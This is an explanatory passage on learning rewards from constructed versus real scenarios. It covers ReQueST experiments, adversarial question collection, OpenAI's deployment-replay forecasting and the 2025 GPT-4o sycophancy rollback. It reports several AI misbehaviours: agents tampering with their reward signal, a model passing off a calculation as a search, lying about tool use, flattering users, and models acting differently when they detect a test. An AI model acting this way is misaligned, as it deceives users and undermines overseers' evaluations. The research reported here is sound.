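| Error rate in simulated gaps | Information per answer | Answers needed, relative to a 10% error rate | Remaining saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 1 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 1.9 | 524 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 4.5 | 224 |
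| 40% | 0.03 bits | 18 | 55 |

These ratios assume that the learner combines answers with ideal efficiency, but simple majority voting is less efficient. With a 10% error rate, the majority of three people is right 97% of the time, and with a 30% error rate it takes 21 people to match that. Needing seven times as many people reduces the saving to about 143. Slower judgements reduce it further, and doubling the time each one takes halves it.

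A several-hundredfold reduction in the number of judgements is still worthwhile even if random errors become much more common, but the smaller reductions typical of selection rules are not. If a rule halves the number of judgements, a rise in the error rate from 10% to about 21% cancels the benefit.

### What people spent on a 3D simulator

The original ReQueST experiments used simulated judges. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues repeated the approach with paid contractors in a 3D arena in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (2022). The agent sees the arena in the first person and has to eat three apples, one behind a gate. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge. In another, two red blocks set its reward signal, and touching them counts as unsafe because it tampers with the signal.

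| Stage | What people did | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Building the generator | 20 contractors explored the arena and recorded 15,000 runs | 160 |
| First round of judging | One contractor judged 500 random imagined trajectories | 8 |
| Second round of judging | One contractor judged 200 trajectories with high or low predicted reward | 2 |

Each judgement was a reward sketch, a curve drawn with the mouse to rate each moment of a short clip from −1 to 1. The 700 sketches took 51 seconds each on average, though the paper also gives about 90 seconds per sketch, which does not match this average. The agent's performance levelled off after roughly 250 sketches, so about three and a half hours of judging might have been enough. The generator accounted for 94% of the human time.

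The selected scenarios do not seem to have taken longer to judge than the random ones. Contractors produced about 20,000 reward values in the first round and 5,000 in the second, at a rate of one every 1.4 seconds in both. That rate is probably based on rounded hours, and both kinds of scenario were artificial. Rahtz and colleagues also kept only two of the four original selection rules, the searches for high and low predicted reward. They dropped the search for disagreement, which in the earlier navigation test had concentrated on the edges of the goal and the trap, where a person might find judging hardest.

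At the cliff edge, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error. All of ReQueST's falls were mistakes by contractors exploring the arena. Repeating the process without the runs that contained these mistakes did not significantly change the finished agent's safety. The standard agent fell more than 900 times even in its best case, but it learned to eat all three apples, while ReQueST's agent averaged two. In the version with blocks, the standard agent mostly pushed the blocks apart to raise its reward signal, and only ReQueST's agent could do the task.

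These figures measure accidents avoided and can't show a saving in human judgement, because the standard algorithm received the true reward and used none. The researchers could easily have added a passive baseline, since they already had 15,000 recorded runs that contractors could have sketched. Without that baseline, the study shows that people can judge imagined 3D scenes well enough to train a fairly competent agent, but it doesn't show that more is learned per hour from imagined scenes than from recorded ones.

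The agent's performance depended heavily on the form of the contractors' answers. When they labelled moments only as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent barely managed to eat one apple, partly because only about 10 of the 500 random trajectories showed an apple being eaten. With sketches, the reward model could learn from every clip, but the better results were not due to sketches alone, since Rahtz and colleagues also programmed a bonus for eating an apple.

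Hours worked don't measure how hard the work was on people. Rahtz and colleagues call it extremely monotonous, and contractors reported mild motion sickness in one round because the interface lagged. The researchers recommend good pay, frequent breaks and shorter sessions spread over more people. Each extra person needs instructions and practice, which adds to the cost.

### When a generator pays for itself

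The 160 hours provide a rough price for a generator. If a passive judgement takes 30 seconds, the same time buys 19,200 of them, which would include about 19 narrow gaps. More generally, a generator that takes $G$ hours to build breaks even at about

$$k = \frac{G\,p}{t}$$

instances of a situation, where $p$ is the situation's frequency and $t$ is the time per passive judgement in hours. For a situation that makes up 1% of ordinary use, the break-even point is 192 instances instead of 19.

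The next table compares the hours needed for different numbers of narrow-gap answers, assuming the 30% error rate for simulated gaps. At that rate, it takes 4.5 simulated answers to match one recorded answer.

| Narrow-gap answers needed | Passive collection | Generator and judging |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 hours | 160 hours |
| 20 | 167 hours | 161 hours |
| 100 | 833 hours | 164 hours |
| 1,000 | 8,333 hours | 197 hours |

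Random error hardly affects the break-even point, because judging is so cheap compared with building the generator. Reusing the generator matters more. A developer who needs ten narrow gaps for one car should collect them passively, but if a second car needs another ten, the generator becomes barely worth building.

Searching existing records reduces the advantage of using a generator. If software filters the records so that people read only about 100 to find each narrow gap, as in the earlier example of screening messages, a generator has to replace about 200 recorded gaps before it saves any time. The table also leaves out what the other 999 passive judgements show about the rest of the reward.

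The 160-hour figure may not carry over to driving, because an arena with apples and a gate is much simpler than a street. It also excludes engineers' time and computing. Developers of language models are in a better position, because an existing model can usually write the scenarios. The main work left for people is checking that the constructed answers are labelled correctly.

### Errors that more answers do not cure

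All these calculations assume that mistakes are independent, so that extra answers average them out. Angluin and colleagues distinguish such errors from persistent ones, where repeating a question produces the same wrong answer. A learner has to compare answers to different but related questions to correct persistent errors, and some learning methods have no known way to do so.

Suppose that people watching a simulated gap on a screen do not feel how close the car is to the cyclist, and judge as if the weights were 2 and 3 when their true weights are 3 and 1. On the one-metre question, 73% of them would then favour the parked cars. A majority of three people would be wrong 82% of the time, and a majority of 21 about 99% of the time, so paying for more answers would make the developer more confident in the wrong reward.

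Asking people the same question twice reveals only their independent errors. If each answer is independently wrong 10% of the time, a person's two answers will disagree 18% of the time. At a 30% error rate, they will disagree 42% of the time. A developer can therefore estimate random error from the rate of disagreement, without knowing the right answers. Repeating the question won't reveal a persistent misreading that people share, because they will agree with themselves and with one another.

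The difference also appears in the reward weights. Extra randomness shrinks all the fitted weights by the same factor, for instance from 3 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5. A car that maximises either reward chooses the same path, so there is no regret. A systematic shift changes the ratio between the weights, which changes the path the car takes through the gap.

### How hypothetical choices depart from real ones

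One possible source of systematic shifts is that the answers have no consequences for the person giving them. Economists call the resulting difference from real choices hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 studies that compared hypothetical choices with real ones, or with choices that had real consequences.

| Field | Studies | Result |
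|---|---|---|
| Environment | 15 | Mixed |
| Consumer goods, mostly food and drink | 18 | 11 found strong evidence of bias |
| Health | 10 | 7 found little or none |
| Transport | 14 | 12 found significant bias |

The fields differ partly because their studies measured different things. Studies of goods often compared how much people would pay, while health studies compared predicted with actual decisions, such as whether patients took up a treatment. Even in health, predictions of refusal were poor. *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?* (Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues, 2018) pooled the results of six studies. Hypothetical choices correctly predicted 88% of the people who actually accepted an option, but only 34% of those who declined it. If half of a population would actually accept an option, predictions with these error rates would put the figure at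 77%.

Hypothetical choices between options matched real behaviour better than hypothetical decisions about whether to accept any option. In one of the food studies that Haghani and colleagues reviewed, shoppers overstated how likely they were to buy a steak, but not how much more they would pay for a better one. A study of salmon found the same pattern. Many studies found that real and hypothetical choices implied the same trade-offs once researchers allowed for differences in how random the choices were. These findings are a reason to ask people which of two paths is better instead of whether one is acceptable, although evidence from shopping may not extend to driving.

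In some studies, trade-offs shifted when choices were hypothetical. In a laboratory experiment on waiting times, the hypothetical and real versions differed only in whether participants actually had to wait and pay. Participants valued avoiding a wait 30% less in the hypothetical version. In a food experiment, information about health risks affected hypothetical choices more, while information about taste affected real ones more. If driving judgements shifted in the same directions, people at a desk would put more weight on safety and less on delay than they would as passengers. A developer might prefer the desk judgements, since being late for work does not obviously make someone a better judge of how much room a cyclist should get.

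Moral stakes may widen the gap between hypothetical and real choices. Haghani and colleagues describe an experiment in which people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but showed no significant bias when choosing a voucher for themselves. The researchers attribute this to people's enjoyment of seeing themselves as generous, which could also influence choices involving real money. People also seem to give less thought to practical matters when a choice is hypothetical. In *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, participants who did not have to pay were less likely to say they had considered whether they needed the product.

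Judgements of passive data can be hypothetical too. A person who rates a recording of real traffic is not in the car, so their answer is as hypothetical as one about a simulated gap. Passive data has an advantage here only when the judgements come from people who experience the result, such as a passenger who asks the car to slow down. A fair budget comparison therefore has to record who judged the passive data as well as where it came from.

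Economists reduce the bias by attaching consequences to the answers. *Can immersive virtual reality be an alternative world for eliciting consumer willingness* describes real choice experiments, in which researchers draw one question at random at the end and participants buy the product they chose. A household robot could similarly carry out one of the motions its owner picked. Consequences can also distort answers, because people may misstate their preferences to influence a decision, as one study in the Haghani review found. Researchers can't use this method for a scenario like a narrow gap with a cyclist in it, because acting on the answer could injure a real cyclist.

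## Matching proposed scenarios to real use

A reward learned from proposed scenarios can work badly in deployment even if people judge every scenario carefully. Rare situations may make up a much larger share of the set than of real use, so a reward that fits the set well on average may fit real use poorly. Individual scenarios may also differ from real ones in ways that change what a developer can learn from people's judgements.

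### Weighting by frequency and by stakes

Suppose a developer has people judge a chatbot's answers to 1,000 messages, half of which show signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI found such signs in about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages. To match real use, the developer can weight each judgement by the real frequency of its kind of message divided by that kind's share of the sample. Each judgement for a rare message then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, and each one for an ordinary message gets almost 2. All 500 judgements for rare messages together count one twentieth as much as a single judgement for an ordinary message.

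The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted judgements that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{500 \times 1.9998^2 + 500 \times 0.0002^2} \approx 500$$

So the weighting discards half of what the developer paid for. But frequency alone is the wrong weight if some mistakes do more harm than others. Multiplying each weight by the harm an error would do gives the following results.

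| Cost of an error on a rare message, relative to an ordinary one | Rare messages' share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 500 |
| 100 | 1% | 510 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 599 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 91% | 599 |

Weighting all judgements equally is right only if an error on a rare message is about 10,000 times as bad as an error on an ordinary one. A developer who just pools the judgements assumes this ratio, perhaps without noticing. The ratio may be reasonable if the rare error is confirming a delusion and the ordinary one is a clumsy sentence, but it is harder to defend if ordinary errors include bad medical advice.

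The weighting matters most when the reward model can't fit both kinds of message. Suppose the model has a single reward weight for agreeing with the user, and people value agreement at 1 in ordinary messages and at −1 in messages that describe a delusion. If both kinds are weighted equally, the fitted value is 0, so the model neither rewards nor penalizes agreement in any message. If they are weighted by frequency, the fitted value is almost 1, so the model rewards agreeing with delusions. A feature that distinguishes the two kinds of message would remove the conflict, and the weighting would then hardly matter. The cyclist example has no such conflict, because the same two reward weights explain people's answers in ordinary traffic and in narrow gaps.

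Restoring real frequencies is less wasteful when the aim is to estimate how often something goes wrong. If 50 of the 500 answers to rare messages are bad, the failure rate is 10%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Rare messages make up 0.01% of real use, so this implies one bad answer to a rare message per 100,000 messages overall, with a standard error of about 13% of that estimate. A random sample of 1,000 messages would have a 90% chance of containing no rare messages. For rare failures, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely and then correcting for the bias.

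### How realistic a query should be

A proposed scenario can also be unlike anything in real use. Reddy and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the weight on realism in ReQueST's search for trajectories. At the highest setting, each step had to follow the learned model of the environment. At zero, a step could lead to any state. In the image-based tasks, however, the search still ran in a compressed representation learned from real images, which kept the results somewhat realistic.

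Unrealistic queries were essential in navigation. Each query showed a single move from the agent's starting corner, and a feasible move covered at most a hundredth of the map's width, so feasible queries could never reach the trap near the opposite corner. Reddy and colleagues tried only the two extremes in this task and call the comparison a sanity check, because they designed the task so that the realistic setting should fail.

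An intermediate weight on realism worked best for recognising digits, because the search needed some freedom to produce the digits missing from the training environment. With no weight on realism, it probably produced too many images that didn't look like digits.

Fully feasible queries worked best in car racing, where the training and test conditions were the same. Without the feasibility constraint, the search for novelty produced queries showing the white void at the edge of the map, which has little to do with driving along a road. Reddy and colleagues add that people may find unrealistic queries hard to interpret, though experiments with simulated users cannot test this.

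How realistic the proposed scenarios should be depends on how far deployment will differ from the environment that supplied the data. Queries should stay close to the recorded data if the developer expects the same conditions, but they have to depart from it somewhat if the developer expects new ones. In that case, the developer also needs at least a small test set from the new setting to tell how much departure is useful.

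### A randomized study of adversarial questions

People can propose scenarios too. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) paid 741 people to write questions about short Wikipedia passages and mark the answers in the text. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group tried to write questions that the language model BERT would get wrong, and another did the same with ELECTRA. Both groups earned 75 cents for five questions, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model. The third group received the same base pay to write questions without trying to fool a model.

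The study covers question answering, where each question has a right answer, rather than reward learning, and its models are long obsolete. But it is one of the few studies that randomized who wrote the adversarial examples and matched the number of questions for each passage.

The table shows how RoBERTa, another model of the period, scored after training on questions written to fool BERT or on ordinary ones. Scores are the percentage of answers that exactly matched the marked words, averaged over three adversarial test sets from earlier work and twelve outside sets on subjects from biomedicine to news. The original data consists of 23,100 ordinary questions from an existing dataset, and each new set adds 11,300.

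| Training questions | Adversarial test sets | Outside test sets |
|---|---|---|
| New adversarial questions that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Random sample of new adversarial questions | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| New ordinary questions | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| Original data plus questions that fooled BERT | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Original data plus random adversarial questions | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Original data plus new ordinary questions | 28.7 | 47.7 |

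Training on adversarial questions raised RoBERTa's scores on other adversarial questions by about nine points but lowered its scores on the outside test sets. BERT's scores on those sets fell more. It did significantly better on nine of the twelve after training on ordinary questions than after training on adversarial ones, and by more than ten points on six of them. RoBERTa did much better with adversarial training on DROP, one of the twelve, which was itself built adversarially.

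Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that fooled BERT. On the outside sets, RoBERTa scored 5.9 points lower when trained on these than when trained on ordinary questions, but only 1.3 points lower when trained on a random sample of all the adversarial questions. The filter changed the mix of subjects. In validation sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that writers learned to avoid dates because BERT was good at them. The filter may also have concentrated mistakes, because a question with a wrongly marked answer counts as fooling a model that answers it correctly. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

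Keeping only the scenarios that a reward model gets wrong, as some of the language-model methods described earlier do, risks the same distortion. The resulting set reflects that model's weaknesses more than what people will ask.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from replayed conversations

Deployment Simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026, forecasts how a new model will behave by giving it ordinary conversations instead of difficult ones. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

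1. Sample messages uniformly from recent conversations with an existing model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have a language model count the known kinds, and record the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, measure real conversations in the same way and compare.

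The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about tool use. It excluded business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and conversations with attachments.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two alternatives. One was Challenging Prompts, which covers only disallowed content and consists of prompts that had previously led OpenAI's models to misbehave. The other was the assumption that each rate would match the previous model's.

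| Test | Alternative | All cases | Cases where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether a rate would rise or fall | Difficult prompts | 20 of 27 correct, against 16 | 12 of 13 correct, against 7 |
| Estimating GPT-5.4's rates | Difficult prompts | Simulation closer in 6 of 9 | Simulation closer in 4 of 4 |
| Estimating GPT-5.4's rates | Unchanged rates | Simulation closer in 11 of 20 | Simulation closer in 8 of 11 |

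For large changes, the simulation predicted the correct direction in 92% of cases and the difficult prompts did so in 54%. Three of the prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt. Without those cases, the simulation was correct in nine out of ten and the prompts in seven out of ten. In the other three misses, the prompts predicted the wrong direction. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the share of unsafe answers to prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

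Overall, the simulation did not predict rates better than assuming they would stay the same (p = 0.66). Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for those the simulation's errors were larger than the change itself. It did better on large changes, but a developer cannot know before release which rates will change a lot.

Williams and colleagues recorded their final GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors, both of which had favored the simulation over the alternatives. The simulation's advantage over difficult prompts in estimating rates remained (p = 0.047), but they do not treat that result as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

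OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer both its own users' messages and those sent to GPT-5.2. Differences between the two sets of messages accounted for errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. The larger errors came from differences between the replay software and the live product, such as tools that behaved differently. For these models, recent conversations were a good guide to what the next model's users would ask.

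The study tests how well a sample of conversations predicts behaviour, without training a reward model on the results. Its difficult prompts also came from real use, so it compares a representative sample of real conversations with one selected for past failures, and doesn't test constructed scenarios. It still supports using a random sample of real use to decide how much each kind of failure should count, even if the judgements that correct those failures come from proposed scenarios.

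OpenAI does not expect its replay experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it describes replay as a complement to adversarial testing.

Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of cases as evaluations, usually because of obvious cues such as exam-style wording. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results would give a misleading picture of its ordinary behaviour.

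OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced about half as many high-severity warnings for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### When the real conversations are public and old

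Researchers outside a company rarely have its conversation logs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share their chats. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. In 63.9% of cases, the WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

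*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study of five models, found that 95% of WildChat's predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Raw errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agentic work, such as lying about tools or misreporting completed tasks. WildChat's conversations are mostly short and involve little agentic work. Old ordinary conversations can therefore substitute for current ones where use has changed little, but not where people have started doing something new.

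Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a language model judged their WildChat replies to be misaligned. For the 11 models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating synthetic tests of serious misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in high-stakes cases, or whether common faults such as overcompliance drive Petri's overall scores, even though Petri is designed to test for rare and serious ones. The second explanation would mean that an average over proposed scenarios can hide the rare failures they were meant to measure, so developers should also report those failures separately.

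### Preferences learned from synthetic answers

Realistic situations are not enough if the labels come from a model that mispredicts what people like. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (September 2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues compared real and synthetic answers to questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They ranked the real answers to each question by votes and divided them into four levels of engagement. They then asked language models to write an answer for each level and used the requested level as the label. A fixed language model scored every answer on its logic, emotional appeal and expression, and a simple predictor learned to rank answers from these scores.

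| Predictor trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers | Synthetic answers | 0.95 |
| Real answers | Synthetic answers | 0.76 |
| Synthetic answers | Real answers | −0.07 |

Guessing would give a correlation of 0. Real engagement is hard to predict, and in a separate test a predictor based on the same kind of scores reached a correlation of only 0.36 on real answers. The synthetic predictor did not learn even that weak pattern.

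When generating answers meant to be more engaging, the language models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanation. Among real answers, engagement rose with emotional appeal and expression, and fell slightly with explicit logic. The synthetic labels were consistent with one another, so a test on more synthetic answers would not have revealed this mismatch.

The study is about what language models predict will engage people, not edge cases, and votes are an imperfect measure of approval. A developer might reasonably want a chatbot to reason more explicitly than a popular Reddit answer does. The result is still a reason for caution about methods such as Crome, where the instruction given to the generating model also determines the label. Asking people to judge some of the constructed answers would show whether they agree with the labels.

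### Keeping scenarios useful in deployment

The simplest remedy is to mix proposed scenarios with ordinary ones. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, compared with adding ordinary questions to the original data, adding random adversarial questions raised RoBERTa's scores by 8.3 points on adversarial sets and lowered them by only 0.7 points on the outside sets. BERT gained 4.7 points and lost 1.8. Adding only the questions that had fooled BERT lowered scores on the outside sets more, by 5.5 points for RoBERTa and 6.1 for BERT. Training on Pathmanathan and Huang's constructed answers likewise preserved accuracy on ordinary pairs only when the original data was also included. A developer who mixes data should keep all the proposed scenarios that people can judge, including those the current model handles correctly, and test rare and ordinary situations separately.

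A generator can also stay closer to real use if it starts from real records. Reddy and colleagues found that their car-racing queries were incomprehensible even with a high weight on realism, so they started each query from a recorded scene. Zhang and colleagues gave language models a real answer from the target level as an example, and the average correlation on real answers rose from −0.07 to 0.12.

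When a model acts as an agent, its simulated tools also need to resemble real ones. In a test on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had a language model invent the tools' responses, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they were trying to forecast. A second model, asked to pick the real session from a pair, chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5% when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A rate of 50% would mean the judge could not tell the two apart. The team had tuned the simulator against this kind of judge, so another judge might still find differences.

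Realistic scenarios can still ask about things that don't matter in deployment. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, address this in the selection rule. Their rule chooses the question $Q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\big[f(R_w, R_{w'})\big]$$

Here $q$ is the person's possible answer, and $w$ and $w'$ are two sets of reward weights sampled from the posterior distribution given that answer. The function $f$ measures how similarly the two rewards behave in the target setting, for example whether they predict the same choices between recorded options there. The best question is the one whose answer is expected to make the remaining plausible rewards agree most closely.

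Suppose a car's reward includes a weight for staying off tram tracks, and the car will be used in a town that has none. A question about tram tracks might have the highest information gain, because the system knows little about that weight. But rewards that differ only in that weight rank every path in the town identically, so the new rule assigns the question zero value.

Ellis and colleagues tested the rule with simulated answers in three cases where questions came from one setting and the reward had to work in another. One used artificial data, one moved from one model of robot arm to another in a simulated feeding task, and one moved from a Reddit forum about pets' health to one about philosophy. The rule outperformed information gain in all three, and they report improvements of up to 85%. The rule needs recordings from the target setting but no human judgements of them. They tested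 only rewards with few parameters and leave large neural networks to future work.

Choosing the target recordings raises the weighting problem again. If $f$ counts every message in a random sample equally, disagreement about the few that show signs of psychosis or mania will barely affect the score, and the rule will produce almost no questions about them. A developer who thinks errors on those messages are far worse has to give them more weight in $f$.

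## Finding features that no scenario varies

If every road in a driving simulator is tarmac, no selection rule can find a comparison that shows how much people mind driving on loose gravel. The relevant feature, metres driven on gravel, is zero for both paths in every comparison, so every scenario has zero expected information gain about that feature's weight, however many the software searches.

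If the reward model includes the feature, the uncertainty about the gravel weight stays as wide as it was before the first question, which gives the developer a visible warning. If the model omits the feature, it has no gravel weight whose uncertainty could warn the developer. The standard errors of the other weights shrink with each answer, and the developer may conclude that the reward is nearly finished.

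### Three kinds of missing feature

| What is missing | In the cyclist example | What the developer sees | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature, from the generator | Every road is tarmac | A weight that stays as uncertain as at the start | Change the generator |
| The feature, from the reward model | Some roads have gravel, but the model does not measure it | Answers that the model predicts badly | Measure the feature and refit |
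| A combination of features, from the generator | Gravel and cyclists both appear, but never together | Nothing unusual | Generate them together |

A feature missing from the reward model can distort the other weights. Suppose a driver in a narrow gap can give a cyclist one more metre of clearance by giving parked cars one metre less, and the true weights are 3 for the cyclist and 1 for the cars. In half of the scenes, the path with more room for the cyclist also crosses gravel, which lowers its reward by 4 units. People choose that path 88% of the time on tarmac and 12% of the time on gravel, or 50% overall. A model that ignores gravel would therefore give the two clearances equal weight, and more answers would only make it more certain. Splitting the answers by road surface would reveal the mistake, if somebody had recorded the surface. The developer could then add the feature and reuse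 the old answers, as He and Dragan's software does.

A missing combination does no harm if the features' effects add up. But people may want a car to give a cyclist more room on gravel, where the cyclist could skid, and scenes with only gravel or only a cyclist cannot show this. Once the features are listed, covering their combinations takes few scenes. With 20 features that are either present or absent, there are 1,140 groups of three. A set of 100 scenes that switches each feature on or off at random has a better than 98% chance of including all eight settings of every group. Measuring how much each combination matters takes many more judgements.

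The hardest gaps to close are features that nobody has thought of, which are usually missing from both the generator and the reward model.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Attenberg and colleagues argue that most selection rules are poorly suited to finding such gaps because they pick cases the model is uncertain about. A hate-speech classifier may confidently label a page harmless because its builders never considered the kind of hatred the page expresses. They mention hatred of data miners as a real example.

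Their 2011 system, Beat the Machine, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find real web pages that a classifier would get wrong. Getting the incentives right took several attempts. In the first version, workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded. When the researchers added instant feedback from the classifier, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that it had flagged, since these were easier to find than hateful pages it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

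The final version gave workers separate tasks for the two kinds of error and paid more for errors the classifier had made confidently. Workers earned 1 cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error they found. For comparison, student interns inspected a random sample stratified by the classifier's confidence, which contains far more errors than a plain random sample.

| Classifier | Errors in the stratified sample | Errors among workers' submissions |
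|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier was 100% confident that the page was harmless. In most errors from the stratified sample, it had only narrowly chosen the wrong label. A new classifier trained on some of the errors that workers found could sort the others correctly, so those errors had patterns in common. It did poorly on the sampled errors, and a classifier trained on the sampled errors did poorly on the ones workers found, so each method revealed mistakes that the other largely missed.

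The percentages are based on submitted pages and exclude the time workers spent searching. Workers also saw the classifier's label before submitting, so they could discard pages it had classified correctly. At the maximum bonus, finding each hate-speech error took about 51 cents in payments and about four checks by trusted judges, compared with about 11 checks for the stratified sample. Paying workers to search was therefore cheaper if a check cost more than about 7 cents for hate speech, or about 23 cents for adult content.

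Human search of this kind, in which people deliberately look for real cases, is a third source of situations alongside passive data and generated scenarios. A developer could pay people to find recorded conversations or street scenes in which a reward model ranks the worse option higher with high confidence, and have other judges confirm each find. The searchers would still be limited to what they could imagine and look up. Attenberg and colleagues also warn that training a model too heavily on its biggest mistakes can badly damage it.

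### What users' reactions reveal

Users run into problems that nobody thought to search for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for these problems without a list of expected failures. A language model reads past ChatGPT conversations, picks out the ones where the user's mood worsens, and judges whether something ChatGPT did could explain the change. It then groups the problems by theme. Conversations where the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

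Some of the failures involve features that people comparing single answers would struggle to see. In one conversation, ChatGPT spent eight turns ending its messages with the same offer to continue, instead of taking the obvious next step. Each offer was harmless on its own, but the repetition annoyed the user. In another, a user asked in ambiguous terms for an Excel macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only after the user had run the code.

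Mood is a weak filter, however. Suppose mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 1% of the others contain a violation (both rates are invented). A reviewer who read only the conversations where mood worsened would find a violation in about one in 50, compared with about one in 95 in a random sample, but would see only about a tenth of all violations.

Some features are so odd that nobody would list them in advance. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same task. Use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

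The discovery depended partly on luck. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its verbal habits, and a researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. OpenAI later found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, although the habit also spread to responses that didn't use that personality. A feature found only through use may be found too late to keep it out of the next model. OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins too.

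### Failures that users miss or reward

Users' reactions reveal little when the answer looks right. Calculator hacking, in which a model presents a calculation as a search, first appeared with GPT-5.1. Users who got the correct number had no obvious reason to complain, and someone judging only the visible answer would have had no reason to mark it down. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught the behaviour before release. They consider this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

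OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking when it forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The replay software seems to have caused most of that error, so a generator can include the right requests and still omit the condition that triggers the failure.

Users may also approve of a failure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

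The passive evidence had supported the release. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have strengthened the case for the update. OpenAI staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests required for release measured it. The company has since said it will add tests for it.

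The changes in the update had also looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them one at a time. This resembles a missing combination of features, although OpenAI was combining changes to training.

Searching for worsening moods may miss much of this behaviour, because people tend to like being flattered. A proposed scenario can test for it directly. The developer asks the same question with and without a mistaken suggestion from the user, and checks whether the reward model's ranking changes.

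### What a chosen list can find

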